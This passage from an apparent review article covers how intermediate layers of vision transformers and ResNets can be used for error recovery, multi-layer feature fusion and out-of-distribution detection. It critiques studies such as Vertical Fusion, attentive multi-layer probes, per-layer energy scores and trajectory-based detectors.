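The entropy of the corrections across layers is 0 if a single layer makes them all and ln 11, or 2.40, if all eleven earlier layers contribute equally. Across the 16 datasets, its correlation with the recovery rate was 0.87. The recovery rate was lower where the layers' class scores differed more on images that both got wrong, with a correlation of −0.77. The researchers conclude that recovery comes from many layers carrying slightly different versions of the same signal, not from layers that disagree.

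The number of classes could produce much of this pattern. With few classes, even a weak early probe is often right by chance, which raises the recovery rate and spreads the corrections evenly across layers. The entropy calculated from the published counts is about 2.39 on PCAM, almost the maximum, and about 1.25 on ImageNet, where the last two of the eleven earlier layers make most of the corrections. All five datasets with ten classes or fewer have recovery rates of at least 67%, and none of the other eleven datasets exceeds 58%. The negative correlation may also depend on the number of classes, because two layers that both fail on a two-class task must have given the same wrong answer, so their scores tend to be alike. The relationship would be more convincing if it held among datasets with the same number of classes.

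*Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) found relatively little overlap between the images that classifiers on different CLIP layers got wrong. The detection task also has only two classes, real and generated.

### Fusing the layers

Vertical Fusion combines activations instead of choosing among finished predictions. It joins the CLS tokens from all twelve blocks of a frozen ViT into one vector of 9,216 numbers. A small network compresses this vector to 256 numbers, which a classifier takes as input. Training minimizes the usual classification loss plus a penalty on correlations between the 256 numbers, so that they don't all repeat the same information.

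Fusion raised average accuracy on the 16 datasets to 91.4%, closing 45% of the gap between the best single layer and the any-layer score, which counts an image as correct if any layer is right. It slightly exceeded the any-layer score on photographs of car models and on satellite images, so it must have combined partial evidence from several layers on images that no single probe could classify. Two other learned methods given the same joined vector averaged 89.6% and 89.0%, so access to all the layers was not enough by itself.

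The gains were smaller under shift:

| Test set | Best single layer | Vertical Fusion | Any layer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 94.5% | 94.9% | 98.0% |
| Waterbirds | 94.7% | 96.0% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 89.9% | 89.9% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 73.1% | 74.4% | 81.0% |
| ImageNet-200-C | 66.8% | 67.6% | 72.8% |
| Average | 83.8% | 84.6% | 89.2% |

Fusion closed only about 15% of the gap here, possibly because it learns from ordinary images how to combine layers, and a corruption can change which layers are reliable. The figures for CelebA and Waterbirds appear to be averages over all images, so they don't show whether fusion helps the rare groups that shortcuts hurt most.

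In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) used attention to weight features from different layers. They took the CLS token and the average of the patch tokens from every block, which gives 24 vectors for a twelve-block ViT. A learned query vector scores each vector, softmax turns the scores into weights, and a linear classifier is applied to the weighted combination. The weights can differ from image to image, unlike those in a fixed average. Across 20 datasets and nine ViTs, accuracy was on average 5.54 points higher than with a linear probe on the last CLS token.

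Much of that gain may not come from earlier layers. Ciernik and colleagues also tested an attention probe that read all the tokens of only the last layer. It gained an average of 5.3 points over the same 20 datasets, almost as much as the multi-layer probe. On house numbers it gained 30 points and the multi-layer probe 27. The last layer's patch tokens held information about the digits, which the baseline missed because it used only the CLS token. Earlier layers seem to matter more for some other tasks. On retina scans, for example, the multi-layer probe gained 6.9 points and the last-layer probe 1.9. The multi-layer probe was also more consistent, while the last-layer probe sometimes did worse than the baseline.

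Each probe was trained on labeled images from the same dataset it was tested on. The results therefore concern adapting a model to a new task and don't establish that a probe would correct a deployed classifier's errors under a shift such as fog.

Di Salvo and colleagues call the layers redundant because the probes' class scores are similar. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that the layers are not redundant because CKA between their activations is low, according to the slides for the conference version of their fusion study, *Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion for Vision Transformers*. The findings are compatible because layers can arrange images differently and still lead to the same answers.

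### Energy scores at each layer

Other methods aim only to notice that an input is unfamiliar. A common score for this is the energy of the class scores f_c:

E(x) = −ln Σ_c exp(f_c(x))

The network usually gives one class a high score on a familiar image, which makes the energy low. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied the energy formula to the activations of every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the probability that the energy is higher for a random unfamiliar image than for a random CIFAR-10 image. Guessing would give 50%.

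| Unfamiliar images | Network output | Best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 88.2% |
| Street-view house numbers | 91.8% | 98.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 94.3% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 71.3% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 84.4% | 99.7% |

The best layers for new classes tended to be late in the network. Early layers also worked well for corruptions, as one would expect if a classifier's late layers are less sensitive to edges and texture.

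At some layers, unfamiliar images had lower energy than familiar ones, the reverse of what the score assumes. This can happen when a shift enlarges activations. In a toy example, the activation (2, 1) has an energy of −2.31. Enlarging it to (4, 1) lowers the energy to −4.05, while shrinking it to (1, 0.5) raises the energy to −1.47. Training pushes up the correct class score at the output, but it doesn't give large activations in a hidden layer a comparable fixed meaning.

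Guglielmo and Masana scored each layer in whichever direction ranked more pairs correctly, so a layer that ranked only 10% of pairs correctly would count as 90%. They also used the results to pick the best layer for each kind of unfamiliar image. Both choices require examples of those images. When they combined the energies of all layers without making these choices, the best method averaged 85.1% on similar datasets and 89.0% on very different ones, below the output's 87.6% and 91.2%. In a ViT-B/16, the hidden layers' advantage was less consistent even with the choices made afterward. The best hidden layer beat the output in three of four comparisons on very different datasets, but in only one of four on similar ones.

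### Unusual paths

In *Representation Trajectories Matters*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) scored an image's whole trajectory through the layers, so they didn't have to choose one layer. They computed the average trajectory of each training class and subtracted it from the image's own. A small network then predicted the remainder at each layer from the remainder at the layer before. The score is the sum of the squared prediction errors, each divided by its usual size on familiar images, so an error of a given size counts more at layers where predictions are usually accurate.

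They added this to an existing detector that uses only the last layer, after removing the part that the detector already accounted for. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector accepted fewer unfamiliar ones in 131 of 152 combinations of model and benchmark, which covered both CNNs and ViTs. The average reduction was 4.3 points. All 76 combinations with CIFAR improved, but only 55 of the 76 with ImageNet did.

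De la Jara and colleagues also corrected answers using layer-to-layer changes. They trained a linear probe on each change and mixed the probes' predictions with those of a last-layer probe. This improved accuracy in 71 of 72 tests on clean images. Under shift, the benefit varied with the architecture and the type of corruption.

### An unusual input is not a wrong answer

If an image belongs to a class the network never learned, any answer the network gives is wrong, so detecting the unfamiliar image also catches the error. But the network may still classify a corrupted image of a familiar class correctly, so detecting the corruption is not enough to identify an error. If a classifier gets 5 of 50 clear photographs wrong and 15 of 50 foggy ones, a perfect fog detector would flag all 50 foggy photographs and score 100% by the measure in the energy table. It would catch 15 of the 20 errors,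 but it would also discard 35 correct answers and miss the 5 errors on clear photographs.

A model can be confident about an input that belongs to none of the classes it has learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* points out that a model that has learned only cars and trucks can confidently call a dog a truck, because its confidence reflects only which of those two labels fits better.

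### What each method must know about the shift

| Method | Needs examples of the shift? |
|---|---|
| Confidence-based stopping, confusion | no |
| Prediction depth | no |
| Vertical Fusion | no |
| Attentive fusion | yes, with labels, since it trains on the new dataset |
| Path surprise | no |
| Best hidden layer for energy | yes, to choose the layer and the direction |

All of these methods except the energy score also need labeled images from the original task or the new one. Choosing the best probing depth requires labeled shifted images. The adapters that correct trajectories helped mainly with corruptions similar to those they were trained on.

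Training a network on examples of one kind of shift can make it worse at detecting another. Guglielmo and Masana trained CIFAR-10 networks to give ImageNet pictures high energy in every hidden convolutional layer. Detection of very different datasets reached 98.5%, compared with 90.4% for the best hidden layer of an ordinary network, although accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.3% to 78.2%. The same networks scored 99.2% on the ranking measure for detecting Gaussian noise, but only 76.0% for Gaussian blur, below the 89.8% achieved by an ordinary network's output.
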